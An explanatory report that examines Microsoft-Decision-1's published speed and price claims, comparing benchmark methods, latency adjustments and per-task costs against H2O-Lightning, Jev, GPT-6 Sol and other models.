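H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1 would probably be faster than Microsoft-Decision-1 if both ran on the same hardware. Microsoft's chart ranks Microsoft-Decision-1 first, with a median response time of 85 milliseconds (ms), and H2O-Lightning second at 210 ms, but Microsoft measured only its own model. The 210 ms is an adjusted figure from JevBench, based on a raw local time of 29 ms.

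### The two published margins

Srivastava's announcement called Microsoft's model "the fastest measured". The first version put its speed at 4.5 times the runner-up's, but the version that Pogorelec reported put it at 2.5 times. The 2.5 figure follows from the times in the chart. The 4.5 figure implies a time of about 380 ms (4.5 × 85 ms) for Quyet-1.0-Large, the original runner-up.

| Version | Runner-up | Runner-up's median | Microsoft's median | Margin |
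| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Quyet-1.0-Large | About 380 ms (implied) | 85 ms | 4.5 times |
| Later | H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1 | 210 ms | 85 ms | 2.5 times |

The margin shrank because H2O-Lightning, at 210 ms, replaced Quyet in second place. Microsoft's own time probably stayed the same, since both versions give the same ratio to GPT-6 Sol. H2O-Lightning's 210 ms would have beaten Quyet on the first day too, so Microsoft must have left it out at first or used a slower time for it.

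Jev seems to be missing from the speed ranking. The editor's note about its late addition, which PyTorchKR cites, does not mention latency. Microsoft would still have ranked first with Jev's published time included. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), the September edition of the JevBench results, lists a median of 650 ms for Jev, much longer than the top two times in Microsoft's chart.

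### Where the times came from

Microsoft timed its own model within one Foundry region, a cluster of data centres in one part of the world, so each request travelled only a short distance. For the rivals, it used adjusted medians from JevBench. A chart caption in 鲍's report describes the times as medians for single requests from the JevBench test set. All the models therefore answered similar questions, but different testers timed them on different machines and networks.

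JevBench sends one request at a time from a server in Germany. For a hosted model such as Jev, the recorded time includes the network trip. Many open models had no commercial service to test. Benchmark Heaven ran some of them on its own servers and reached others through their developers' demonstration sites. Times from such set-ups tend to be too low, because there is little or no competing traffic and sometimes no network trip. To approximate a busy commercial service, the site doubles them, and it adds another 150 ms for models on its own servers:

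adjusted time = 2 × raw time + 150 ms

For H2O-Lightning the steps are:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Raw median, measured locally | 29 ms |
| Doubled | 58 ms |
| With 150 ms added | 208 ms |

Microsoft's chart shows the 208 ms figure as 210 ms. Only 29 ms of it, or 14%, was measured. The rest comes from an adjustment that Benchmark Heaven labels "an assumption, not a measurement".

The doubling is a reasonable guess. On a shared server, some requests have to wait for others to finish. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time S to process, queueing theory gives

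average time = S × [1 + ρ / (2(1 − ρ))]

where ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy. The result is 2S when ρ is two-thirds, so the doubling fits a server that is busy two-thirds of the time. H2O-Lightning would average about 44 ms on a server that is busy half the time and about 160 ms on one that is busy 90% of the time. Real servers often process several requests together, so these figures are only a rough guide.

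The extra 150 ms matters more, because it makes up 72% of the adjusted time. It also increases fast models' times by the largest proportion. The full adjustment multiplies a raw time of 29 ms by seven but a raw time of 300 ms by only 2.5. If one model takes 29 ms and another takes 58 ms on the same server, their adjusted times are 208 and 266 ms, so the second model's time is 28% longer instead of 100% longer.

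The adjustment matters less for Quyet. If its 380 ms came from the same formula, its raw time was about 115 ms. Microsoft's model, at 85 ms, would still be faster, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 4.5.

### H2O.ai's objection

H2O.ai, the company behind H2O-Lightning, disputes Microsoft's comparison. It says in the model's description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that Microsoft compared a measured time for its own model with an adjusted time for H2O-Lightning. On measured times alone, H2O-Lightning takes 29 ms and Microsoft's model takes 85 ms, which makes the runner-up in Microsoft's comparison almost three times as fast.

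The raw times are not a fair comparison either. The 29 ms excludes network delay and most of what a commercial service does around the model, such as checking credentials and queueing requests. Microsoft's 85 ms is for a hosted service, so it includes at least some of this overhead. A company that called H2O-Lightning through a similar service would wait longer than 29 ms.

The difference can be large. In Pipecat's *voice readiness*, a test of language models for voice assistants, Qwen3.8-27B had a median time of 649 ms through a hosted service. A compressed version had a median of 101 ms on a single local graphics card, with no network trip. Compression and different hardware explain some of the 548 ms gap, so network and service delay don't account for all of it. But the sixfold ratio is a poor measure of the model's own speed.

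H2O.ai still has a good point, because the 150 ms is far too large an allowance for a comparison with a model measured inside one region. A signal takes roughly that long to travel from Germany to the west coast of the United States and back, while a round trip within a region usually takes a few milliseconds at most. Microsoft's comparison therefore adds a long network delay to H2O-Lightning's time and only a short one to its own model's.

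It takes little arithmetic to find how much delay H2O-Lightning could absorb before it fell behind:

- Without the doubling, it stays ahead if the network and service add less than 85 − 29 = 56 ms.
- With the doubling, it stays ahead if they add less than 85 − 58 = 27 ms.

A well-run service in the same region could probably keep the extra delay below 27 ms. H2O-Lightning would then be faster even with the allowance for a busy server.

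### The measurement from Germany

On 10 October, the day after the launch, JevBench measured a median response time of 459 ms for Microsoft's model over 124 requests, including network delay. That is more than five times Microsoft's own figure. It is also more than twice H2O-Lightning's adjusted time, which reverses the two models' order in Microsoft's chart.

| Times compared | H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1 | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Faster model |
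| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw local time against Microsoft's in-region time | 29 ms | 85 ms | H2O-Lightning, 2.9 times |
| JevBench's adjusted time against Microsoft's in-region time | 208 ms | 85 ms | Microsoft, about 2.5 times |
| JevBench's adjusted time against JevBench's measured time | 208 ms | 459 ms | H2O-Lightning, 2.2 times |

Microsoft published the comparison in the middle row, the only one of the three that its model wins. No row compares two times measured under the same conditions.

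Distance could explain most of the gap between 85 and 459 ms. If the requests from Germany went to the eastern United States, each round trip took around 100 ms. A program that opens a new encrypted connection needs about three round trips to get an answer: one to make contact, one to agree on the encryption and one for the request. That would raise 85 ms to about 385 ms without any change in the model. A program that keeps its connection open avoids the first two. The rest of the gap could come from heavy traffic on a service that was one day old.

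Both figures can therefore be right for different customers. A company whose software runs in the same region as the model can expect about 85 ms, while one that calls it from another continent may see several hundred. Moving the software closer could save the second company up to 374 ms per decision, about three times the 123 ms gap between the two models in the middle row of the table.

The comparison with Jev is somewhat fairer, because JevBench timed both models as hosted services from the same place in Germany and adjusted neither time. Microsoft's model took 459 ms and Jev took 650 ms, so Microsoft's was about 1.4 times as fast. However, the two runs were about three weeks apart, and Jev's servers may simply be farther away.

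A model's speed score can depend on the service that runs it. In JevBench's September results, Jev scored 88 out of 100 for speed through Classifier.dev, a commercial service, and 83 through TypeSafe's own interface. The model was the same, so the difference came from something else, such as the servers, the connection or stored answers.

### What the models' sizes suggest

A rough calculation can show which model should be faster on equal hardware. In a single pass, a model of this type performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads:

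operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

According to Benchmark Heaven, the average JevBench decision has about 950 input tokens. Microsoft's model has nine billion parameters and needs about 17 trillion operations to process them. H2O-Lightning has about four billion parameters and needs about 7.6 trillion operations. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for a modern data-centre chip, Microsoft's model would take about 43 ms and H2O-Lightning about 19 ms.

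H2O-Lightning should therefore be a little over twice as fast on the same chip with equally good software. A customer would notice a smaller difference, because network and service delays add the same amount of time to both. With 20 ms of shared delay, the times would be 63 and 39 ms, a ratio of 1.6.

Size doesn't fully explain the differences in speed. Strands-Decider has about two billion parameters and should be even faster, but Microsoft named H2O-Lightning as the runner-up. Hardware may be the reason. In September, Benchmark Heaven ran some open models, including jeff, on an ordinary processor, although jeff's developer recommends a graphics chip. Even the raw times on JevBench therefore come from different machines.

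Microsoft's model is 24 ms slower than the other model, so it isn't the fastest. It is more accurate in Microsoft's own comparison, though, which is a good reason for some customers to choose it despite the delay.

### The November version

In November, Microsoft described Microsoft-Decision-1.1 as more than twice as fast as the October model. The new base model, Gemma 4 26B A4, explains much of this. It has 26 billion parameters but uses only about four billion per token, so it does less than half as much arithmetic as the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. By the formula above, that alone would make it about 2.25 times faster. Microsoft also wrote its own inference engine, the software that runs the model.

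If the claim refers to the same kind of measurement as the 85 ms, the new model's median is below 43 ms. That would still be slower than H2O-Lightning's raw 29 ms, but faster than the 58 ms that allows for a busy server. A distant customer would get much less than the claimed speedup. If 374 of the 459 ms measured from Germany had nothing to do with the model, halving the other 85 ms would cut the total to about 416 ms, a 9% improvement.

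### A test that would settle it

Outside tests have not settled whether Microsoft-Decision-1 is the fastest. Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, compared the latency of eight decision models for the software company Arize, but published the results two days before Microsoft's launch. Version 2.1 of the newer Decision Index, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines six evaluations, all of which measure answer quality rather than speed.

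A fair test would run both models on the same kind of machine in the same region, with the same requests and load. Only Microsoft can do this fully, by running H2O-Lightning on the hardware it uses for its own model, because it doesn't publish that model's weights. An outsider could get fairly close by renting a server in the same Azure region, running H2O-Lightning on it as a web service, and calling both models from a third machine nearby. The two models might still be on different chips, so the result would show which service is faster but leave some doubt about which model is.

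The tester would have to use the same type of routing for both models, as well as the same region. Cloud companies often sell a model in regional and global versions, and the global version can send a request to data centres in many countries. The *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report*, based on months of measurements of Amazon's AI service at five-minute intervals, found that global routing was slower than a direct regional connection and suffered most under heavy load. Microsoft sells Microsoft-Decision-1.1 in both versions, so a tester who used the global version for one model and a local server for the other would repeat the original problem.

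For the load, testers could borrow a method from MLPerf, a widely used set of benchmarks for AI hardware. Signal65's *Analyzing Microsoft Azure ND GB200 v6 VMs Inference Performance* (2025) describes MLPerf's "server" scenario, in which requests arrive at random intervals and the system must complete each one within a strict time limit. To replace JevBench's assumed doubling with a measurement, testers could run each decision model this way and raise the number of requests per second until the model began to miss the limit.

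The tester should alternate between the models and repeat the test on several days, because hosted services change speed from week to week. In a thread on Microsoft's support forum, *latency with azure open ai in general as compared*, a customer reported that their GPT-4.1 mini deployment had slowed from about 500 ms to between 800 and 1,300 ms, a change that could reverse almost any ranking of decision models. A reply attributed such slowdowns to bursts of traffic from other customers.

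The results should include the slowest responses as well as the median. Testers often report the 95th percentile, the time that 95% of requests beat. Jev's was 720 ms in September, only 11% above its median, so its speed was quite steady. Slow responses matter most when decisions run one after another. In a chain of 20 decisions, the chance that at least one is slower than the 95th percentile is

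1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if slow responses occur independently. Suppose one model takes 85 ms on 19 of the 20 decisions and 800 ms on the other, and a second model always takes 110 ms. The first has the better median but needs 2.4 seconds for the whole chain, and the second needs 2.2 seconds.

Measuring slow responses takes many requests. Only about six of JevBench's 124 requests to Microsoft's model were slower than the 95th percentile, so one or two unusually slow responses could shift that percentile considerably. A test with 10,000 requests would have about 500 above the 95th percentile. At 950 tokens per request, all 10,000 would cost about 40 cents at the model's list price.

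The tester should also report each model's accuracy on the same requests. The fastest model in Pipecat's test had a median of 62 ms and failed half its turns.

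## What does 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol mean in practice?

The figure compares median response times for a single decision. Microsoft's model has a median of 85 ms for callers in the same region, so a ratio of 35 implies about 3 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. A program waiting for one decision saves about 2.9 seconds. Whole jobs usually speed up much less, because they include work that a decision model doesn't do. In Microsoft's trials, reported speedups ranged from 3 to 100 times, depending on the task and the language model used for comparison.

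### Where the three seconds go

A rough formula for the response time of a language model is

response time = D + n_in / r_in + n_out / r_out

Here D is the delay from the network and the service, n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and r_in and r_out are the speeds at which the model processes input tokens and generates output tokens. Generating output is usually the slowest part, because the model can process its input all at once but has to generate output one token at a time.

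OpenAI's figures for an older model give some idea of the writing speed. OpenAI's *previewing ultrafast* describes a special service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens per second. Kylon's *OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast mode at up to 14x the speed* relays a claim by OpenAI that this is as much as 14 times the standard speed, which would make the standard speed about 54 tokens per second. Suppose GPT-6 Sol writes at that speed, and the network, the service and the reading take 0.3 seconds together. A response of 3 seconds then has about 145 output tokens:

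0.3 + 145 / 54 ≈ 3.0 seconds

GPT-6 Sol spends 2.7 seconds, or 90% of its response time, writing its answer. Microsoft-Decision-1 skips this step. Its size suggests that it spends about 43 of its 85 ms reading a typical JevBench request.

Microsoft's model is probably also much smaller than GPT-6 Sol, whose size OpenAI keeps secret. We can estimate how much of the ratio comes from leaving out the text by supposing that the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the same 145 tokens. For each token, the chip would have to load nine billion parameters from memory, or about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 3.3 trillion bytes per second, that takes about 5.5 ms, so the text would take 0.8 seconds and the whole response about 0.9 seconds.

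By this estimate, leaving out the text makes the model about ten times faster, and using a smaller model on a faster service accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. Any decision model of similar size, including Jev and the open models, would therefore provide most of the speedup.

### What Microsoft left out about GPT-6 Sol

Srivastava made the claim without giving the reasoning setting, output length or prompt used for GPT-6 Sol, and the reports by Pogorelec and 鲍 don't include them either. It is also unclear who timed GPT-6 Sol, or from where. If the time came from JevBench, as the times for the rival decision models did, it includes network travel time from Germany, but the 85 ms for Microsoft's model doesn't.

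The missing settings could change the ratio greatly. The table varies only the output length, keeping the assumed speed of 54 tokens per second and the 0.3 seconds for everything else.

| What GPT-6 Sol writes | Output tokens | Response time | Ratio to 85 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bare label | 2 | 0.34 s | 4 |
| A short structured answer | 15 | 0.58 s | 7 |
| The same answer after brief reasoning | 145 | 3.0 s | 35 |
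| The same answer after longer reasoning | 500 | 9.6 s | 112 |

A ratio of 35 therefore suggests that GPT-6 Sol either reasoned for a while or wrote an explanation. Developers can choose how much OpenAI's models reason, and a lower setting would have reduced the ratio but might also have made GPT-6 Sol less accurate. The fairest comparison would use the lowest setting at which GPT-6 Sol is at least as accurate as Microsoft's model on the same questions.

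The speed ratio also depends on the prompt. An instruction such as "explain your answer" can add a hundred tokens or more to the output, which increases the ratio. A long input reduces the ratio because both models have to process it. With 9,500 input tokens, ten times the JevBench average, Microsoft's model would take about 430 ms to process the input and 470 ms in total. If GPT-6 Sol also took about 390 ms longer to process the input than at the average length, its total would be almost 3.4 seconds, and the ratio would be about 7.

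Running the language model on a faster service would have a similar effect. At 750 tokens per second, 145 tokens take 0.2 seconds, which brings the whole response down to 0.5 seconds and the ratio to about 6. OpenAI currently offers that speed only for GPT-5.6 Sol and only to selected customers.

Many developers also wouldn't use GPT-6 Sol for simple decisions. Benchmark Heaven included a few quick language models in its September test and had them answer in a fixed format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 82 out of 100 for speed, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 78 at its low reasoning setting. Jev, the best-known decision model, scored 83 with a median of 650 ms. These scores are not times, but they suggest that Gemini was nearly as fast as Jev. Microsoft's model took 459 ms from the same place in October. A company that already uses a quick language model with short answers should expect a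 speedup closer to 1.5 times than to 35, at least over a long-distance connection.

### Twenty decisions in a row

An agent investigating a billing complaint might first decide which account to open, then whether the charge looks wrong, then which policy applies. The table shows the total for 20 such decisions.

| Model | Time per decision | 20 decisions in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, called from the same region | 85 ms | 1.7 s |
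| Microsoft-Decision-1, called from Germany | 459 ms | 9.2 s |
| GPT-6 Sol, implied by Microsoft's ratio | About 3 s | About 60 s |

The customer in Germany still saves about 50 seconds, but the speedup is only 6.5 times. If the 3 seconds for GPT-6 Sol don't include a long network trip, the same distance would slow GPT-6 Sol down too, and the speedup would be about 7 times.

The total for GPT-6 Sol may be too low, because a reasoning model writes more when a question is hard. If 18 of the decisions take 3 seconds each and two harder ones take 15 seconds each, the median is still 3 seconds but the total is 84 seconds. A decision model does roughly the same computation for every input of a given length, so its times should vary less.

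PyTorchKR notes that one request can hold several questions about the same material, so some sets of 20 decisions don't have to run in sequence. If the 20 decisions fit into four requests with five questions each, and the extra questions add little time, the customer in Germany waits about 1.8 seconds instead of 9.2. That is about as long as 20 separate requests take from within the region.

Language models, like decision models, can answer several questions in one call. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a customer's payouts have been failing for three days, and a program has to determine which team should handle the customer's message, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is. A decision model returns three sets of probabilities, while a language model writes all three answers in one structured reply. At ten tokens per answer and without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol could write 20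 answers in about 4 seconds. The comparison between 1.7 and 60 seconds therefore applies only if each decision has to wait for the previous one.

### When decisions are only part of the job

Suppose an agent takes 100 seconds to handle a refund request. It spends 30 seconds making ten decisions with GPT-6 Sol and 70 seconds searching databases and drafting an email. If the decisions become 35 times faster, they take 0.9 seconds and the whole job takes 70.9 seconds, so the agent is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

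The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of speeding up one part of a task:

speedup of the whole job = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

where f is the share of the time that goes to decisions and s is the factor by which they become faster. For the refund request, f is 0.3 and s is 35. The table also gives results for s = 7, which is roughly what a distant customer might see.

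| Share of time spent on decisions | Speedup of the whole job if decisions are 35 times faster | If they are 7 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 8.0 times | 4.4 times |

Unless decisions take up most of the time, it hardly matters whether they become 7 or 35 times faster. In the refund example, even instant decisions would save only 30 of the 100 seconds. The newer Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which Microsoft describes as more than twice as fast as the October model, would save about another half second.

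The speedup also depends on what the company used before. If the agent had made its ten decisions with a fast language model at 0.6 seconds each, the job would have taken 76 seconds, and switching to Microsoft's model would make it only 1.07 times as fast.

Some workflows consist mostly of decisions. Microsoft writes in its November announcement that a workflow with AI agents can make hundreds of them. Making 300 decisions in sequence takes about 26 seconds at 85 ms each, compared with 15 minutes at 3 seconds each.

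Ordinary code is even faster when it can make the decision. In a sales demonstration that Microsoft published in October, one fictional customer had asked the seller not to contact them until a certain date. The application's code enforced that request, and no model could override it. Microsoft also warns there that a model can add delay and cost without any benefit when a few conditions are enough to make the decision.

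### Microsoft's trials on its own work

Microsoft has published speed results from six trials. The first four in the table come from the October launch, and the last two from later posts on Microsoft's Foundry blog.

| Trial | Cases | Compared with | Reported speed | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xbox: sorting player feedback | More than 10,000 | GPT-6 Sol | More than 14 times faster | "Competitive" |
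| Copilot: grading responses | Not reported | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 times faster | "Competitive" |
| Incident response: finding relevant information | Not reported | An unnamed language model | Faster, no figure | Better, no figure |
| Microsoft Discovery: scoring experiments | Not reported | An unnamed language model | 3 times faster; the whole process nearly 4 times | Scores 46 times more consistent |
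| Foundry Evaluations: judging responses | 60 timed checks | 12 language models | 3.6 to 15 times faster | Error rates published |
| Work IQ: choosing a search tool | 13 timed questions | Always using the slowest tool | 5.6 s instead of 22.3 s | Routing accuracy tested separately |

The Xbox trial is the only one that, like the headline claim, compares Microsoft's model with GPT-6 Sol, and it found a speedup of 14 times, less than half the headline figure. This may be because player feedback from surveys, Steam and X is often only a sentence or two long, so GPT-6 Sol may have needed less reasoning than it did on JevBench. If Microsoft's model took 85 ms per item, GPT-6 Sol would have taken about 1.2 seconds.

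Speed also matters less for this kind of work because a program can sort many items at once. Sorting 10,000 items one after another would take about 14 minutes at 85 ms each and 3.3 hours at 1.2 seconds each. With 20 requests running at a time, those times would fall to less than a minute and about ten minutes. Researchers who spend days on a report would barely notice the difference. They might care more about the price, which Microsoft put at one two-hundredth of GPT-6 Sol's.

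The Xbox trial's main gap is the lack of a comparison with human labels. Kim and Qardahji say the researchers defined the themes themselves, but Microsoft's "competitive" could refer to accuracy or only to agreement with GPT-6 Sol. Agreement would be a poor measure because it wouldn't show which model was right when they differed. If each model sorted 85% of the items correctly, they could agree on as few as 70%. A few hundred randomly chosen items, labelled by people who hadn't seen either model's answers, would be enough to estimate each model's accuracy.

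### Two results for the same kind of judging

The Copilot team's figure of 100 times is the largest, and it looks less typical after the later trial in Foundry Evaluations. Kim and Qardahji gave the same 60 checks to Microsoft's model and 12 language models, one at a time. The checks were for whether a response was coherent or an agent had completed its task. The median time was 0.59 seconds for Microsoft's model and between 2.14 and 8.97 seconds for the language models. GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the 12, so its median was at most about 15 times that of Microsoft's model, rather than 100 times.

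Both results could still be right. If GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 8.5 seconds to judge a response, it is 100 times slower than a model that takes 85 ms and 14 times slower than one that takes 590 ms. The disagreement might then come entirely from Microsoft's model, which was seven times slower in the November trial than in the launch chart. Reading long records of an agent's work may have taken extra time, and the network or the evaluation software may have added some delay. Outsiders can't confirm this without the Copilot team's sample size and median times.

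The November trial is also the best available check on the ratio of 35, because its 12 language models included GPT-6.1 Sol, the successor to GPT-6 Sol. Like the others, GPT-6.1 Sol took at most 15 times as long as Microsoft's model. The language models wrote 170 to 440 tokens per check, while Microsoft's model returned about two. At 54 tokens per second plus 0.3 seconds, writing 170 to 440 tokens would take 3.4 to 8.4 seconds, fairly close to the measured range. Output length seems to explain most of the difference in this trial.

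Kim and Qardahji call the ratios rough and note that other Microsoft posts report larger speedups on other tasks. Sixty checks are enough to show that Microsoft's model is several times faster, but not to measure its slowest responses. The checks covered only two kinds of question, and the results vary a lot between kinds. Still, this is the only one of the six trials with both response times and error rates for named language models. Microsoft's model made more errors than the four OpenAI models closest to it in strictness.

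### Incident response and Discovery

The incident-response trial is the hardest to assess. Microsoft reported that its model found relevant information better and faster than a language model, but Pogorelec's account gives no figures and doesn't name the other model. To judge the claim, readers would need to know at least what share of the relevant material each model found and how much irrelevant material it returned. For an engineer fixing an outage, finding the log entry that explains it matters more than saving a few seconds.

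In the results from Microsoft Discovery, scoring became three times faster, but the whole process of evaluating experiments and revising plans became nearly four times faster. By Amdahl's law, faster scoring alone can't explain this, because even a process made up entirely of scoring would become only three times faster.

Something else must have become faster too, or happened less often. The more consistent scores may have led the agents to revise their plans fewer times. If scoring had taken 60% of the time, making it three times faster would speed up the whole process 1.7 times, and fewer or shorter rounds would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. That would be a benefit of the model only if the final plans were equally good, because an agent can also finish sooner by giving up on improvements too early. To rule this out, Microsoft would have to report the number of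 rounds and the quality of the results with each model.

### Choosing a faster tool

Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) describes an employee's personal experiment with Work IQ, a service that lets AI agents search a company's emails, meetings, chats and files. Its `ask` tool passes a question to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches and writes a full answer in 22 to 34 seconds. The `retrieve` tool only searches, which takes about 10 seconds, and `fetch` reads a known record in about one second. `ask` and `fetch` gave the same answer to "Who is my manager?", but `ask` took 20 to 25 seconds and `fetch` took 1.3 seconds.

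The employee used a decision model to pick a tool for each question and check whether the result answered it. On 13 real questions, the median time was 5.6 seconds with this routing and 22.3 seconds with `ask` alone. The routed answer arrived first on 12 of the 13 questions. This gain is especially useful for a voice assistant, where users wait in silence for the answer.

However, Jev, not Microsoft-Decision-1, did the routing in the timed test, and the gain came mostly from avoiding the slow tool rather than from faster decisions. Suppose the app calls the decision model twice per question, once to choose a tool and once to check the result. If each call took 3 seconds instead of Jev's 0.65, the median would rise to roughly 10 seconds, still less than half of 22.3 seconds. A language model could therefore have delivered much of the same improvement.

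A separate test of routing accuracy did include Microsoft-Decision-1. It got 128 of 134 questions right, the same as OpenAI's Decisions API, while Jev got 131. On a second set of 102 questions, Microsoft's model got 92 right and Jev got 91. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A model with only 421 million parameters, trained by the employee for this purpose in 17 minutes, got 110 of the 134 right.

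One person wrote the questions and ran everything from Singapore on a single company account, so other users may see quite different times and error rates. Wrong choices also cost time. If the app notices each one and falls back on `ask`, it loses another 22.3 seconds. With 6 errors in 134 questions, that adds an average of

(6 / 134) × 22.3 s ≈ 1.0 second

per question, almost 12 times the 85 ms that the decision itself would take. For an app like this one, fewer routing errors would save more time than a faster decision model.

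## What does a decision cost when output is free?

Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million decisions with 1,000 input tokens each cost $42. PyTorchKR reports the same price for Foundry and OpenRouter. LLM Reference's catalogue, *Microsoft Foundry Models*, still listed this price on 5 November.

Microsoft-Decision-1.1, the successor, costs more if a customer wants the processing to stay in one part of the world. Some companies need this for legal reasons.

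| Where the processing takes place | Price per million input tokens | A million decisions of 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere (Global Standard) | $0.042 | $42 |
| US Data Zone | $0.046 | $46 |
| EU or Asia-Pacific Data Zone | $0.050 | $50 |

PyTorchKR and Pogorelec report that the October model was generally available at launch, but Kim and Qardahji, who work at Microsoft, describe it as a public preview. Preview services often come with weaker guarantees, so a company that plans around the price should check which terms apply.

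### Why free output costs Microsoft little

Providers of language models usually charge several times as much for output as for input, because each output token needs its own pass through the model. Microsoft-Decision-1 generates no text, and once it has processed the request, producing the probabilities takes almost no further computing.

Kim and Qardahji counted about two output tokens per call. Even if Microsoft charged five times as much for output as for input, those tokens would add only about 1% to the cost of a decision with 1,000 input tokens.

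Customers can still save a lot, because a language model would have charged them for its text. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) compares Jev with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model, on 400,000 short queries, assuming 250 input tokens per query, plus 50 output tokens for GPT-5 nano. The job costs $4.20 on Jev and $13 on GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano's input price is $0.05 per million tokens (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*), so $5 of the $13 is for reading the queries and $8 is for writing the answers. Jev's free output therefore accounts for $8 of the $8.80 saving.

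However, the question, the options and their descriptions all count as input. Suppose a program sorts 40-token player comments into 30 categories, each described in 15 tokens. The category descriptions make up 450 of the 490 tokens, or 92% of the bill. Shorter descriptions would save money but could make the model less accurate.

Providers of many language models discount text that a program repeats from one request to the next. In Parikh's example, this discount would reduce GPT-5 nano's cost from $13 to $8.50. Microsoft's Azure price list has no such discount for Microsoft-Decision-1, so a customer pays full price for the same 30 categories with every request.

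### What real jobs cost

Several users have published what they paid for decisions. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes a queue of 9,081 uncertain product matches that human reviewers were never going to clear. Jev judged all of them for 32 cents. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) reports the measured cost of scoring text for a newsletter dashboard. Jev's price is the same as Microsoft's, so the same work would cost roughly as much with Microsoft. The last column divides the cost of each request by $0.042 per million tokens.

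| Job | Model | Cost per request | Implied input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| paddo: judging product matches | Jev | $0.000035 | About 840 |
| Karo: answering four questions about a text | Jev | $0.000126 | 3,000 |
| Kim and Qardahji: judging AI responses | Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.00012 | About 2,900 |

A request that fills the model's context window of 32,768 tokens costs about $0.0014.

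Costs become noticeable when one user action leads to many decisions. Willison has experimented with using Jev to improve search results. A simple algorithm finds 100 candidates, and Jev scores each one for relevance. At 300 tokens per candidate, a search would cost about $0.0013, so a site with a million searches a day would pay around $1,260 daily.

### The prices of other models

Small language models have similar input prices. The table shows the cost of a million decisions with 1,000 input tokens each. A bare structured answer takes about 15 output tokens, and brief reasoning brings the total to about 145. The prices are LLM Reference's for models in Foundry, except GPT-5 nano's output price of $0.40 per million tokens, which is calculated from Parikh's example.

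| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | With 15 output tokens | With 145 output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.042 / free | $42 | $42 |
| Ministral 3B | $0.04 / $0.04 | $41 | $46 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $56 | $108 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $0.075 / $0.30 | $80 | $119 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $108 | $173 |

Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, costs about the same as Microsoft's model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs only about 2.6 times as much if it gives short answers. A company that already uses one of these models would save little money by switching, although it might get faster or more reliable answers. Small price differences in the table mean little, because models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

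OpenAI's Decisions API seems to be in the same broad price range. PyTorchKR cites a Benchmark Heaven ranking that includes it and covers only services with costs and response times similar to Jev's. Foundry customers have been able to buy the Decisions API on the same platform as Microsoft's own model since 22 October, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026).

### Several questions about one document

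A company often needs several answers about the same document, and the cost then depends on how the provider bills the shared text. If the document has S tokens and each of k questions has q tokens, the two possible bills are

document billed once: S + k × q

document billed for every question: k × (S + q)

For a long document and short questions, the second bill is almost k times the first.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found both methods among decision models. One of its tests asks 15 questions about each document. With Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1, the document is billed once, and the test uses about 9,000 input tokens per document. Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 reads the document again for each question, and about 63,000 tokens are billed. At Microsoft's price, a million such documents would cost about $380 by the first method and $2,650 by the second.

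Most of the decision models that Artificial Analysis tested bill the document once when several questions are asked about it. PyTorchKR's account of Microsoft's documentation explains how to combine questions but not how Microsoft bills them. A developer can easily check, because every response includes the number of tokens used. If adding a second question about a long document nearly doubles that number, Microsoft is billing the document twice.

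### Cost per task

Because of these differences, a low token price doesn't guarantee a low bill. Artificial Analysis therefore calculates the cost of running a million tasks from its own tests. In November, that cost ranged from $14 for Celeris-1.1 Decision to $859 for Clef among decision models.

| Model | Document billed | Token price | Cost of a million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Once | About $0.03 per million | $102 |
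| GLiDE v1.2 | For every question | $0.04 per million | $780 |
| Decider v1.2 | Once | Twice Decider Flash's | $68 |
| Decider Flash v1.2 | For every question | Half of Decider's | $196 |

GLiDE's token price is only a third higher than Drex Max's, but its tasks cost nearly eight times as much. Decider Flash is priced lower than Decider but costs almost three times as much to use. Its lower price would help only programs that ask one or two questions at a time.

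Microsoft's model would cost about $140 per million of these tasks if it used as many tokens as Drex Max, and about $820 if it used as many as GLiDE. Based on these rough estimates, the billing method could matter far more than a difference of a cent or so in the price per million tokens.

For language models, the length of the answer has an even larger effect. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $6,240 per million tasks at its highest reasoning setting, although its input price is only about 2.4 times Microsoft's. Drex Max's cost suggests that an average task has about 3,400 input tokens, which would account for only $340 of that amount. At $0.50 per million output tokens, the rest would pay for nearly 12,000 reasoning tokens per task. GPT-6 Luna costs $1,530 at its highest setting. Both language models cost more than Drex Max but also scored higher.

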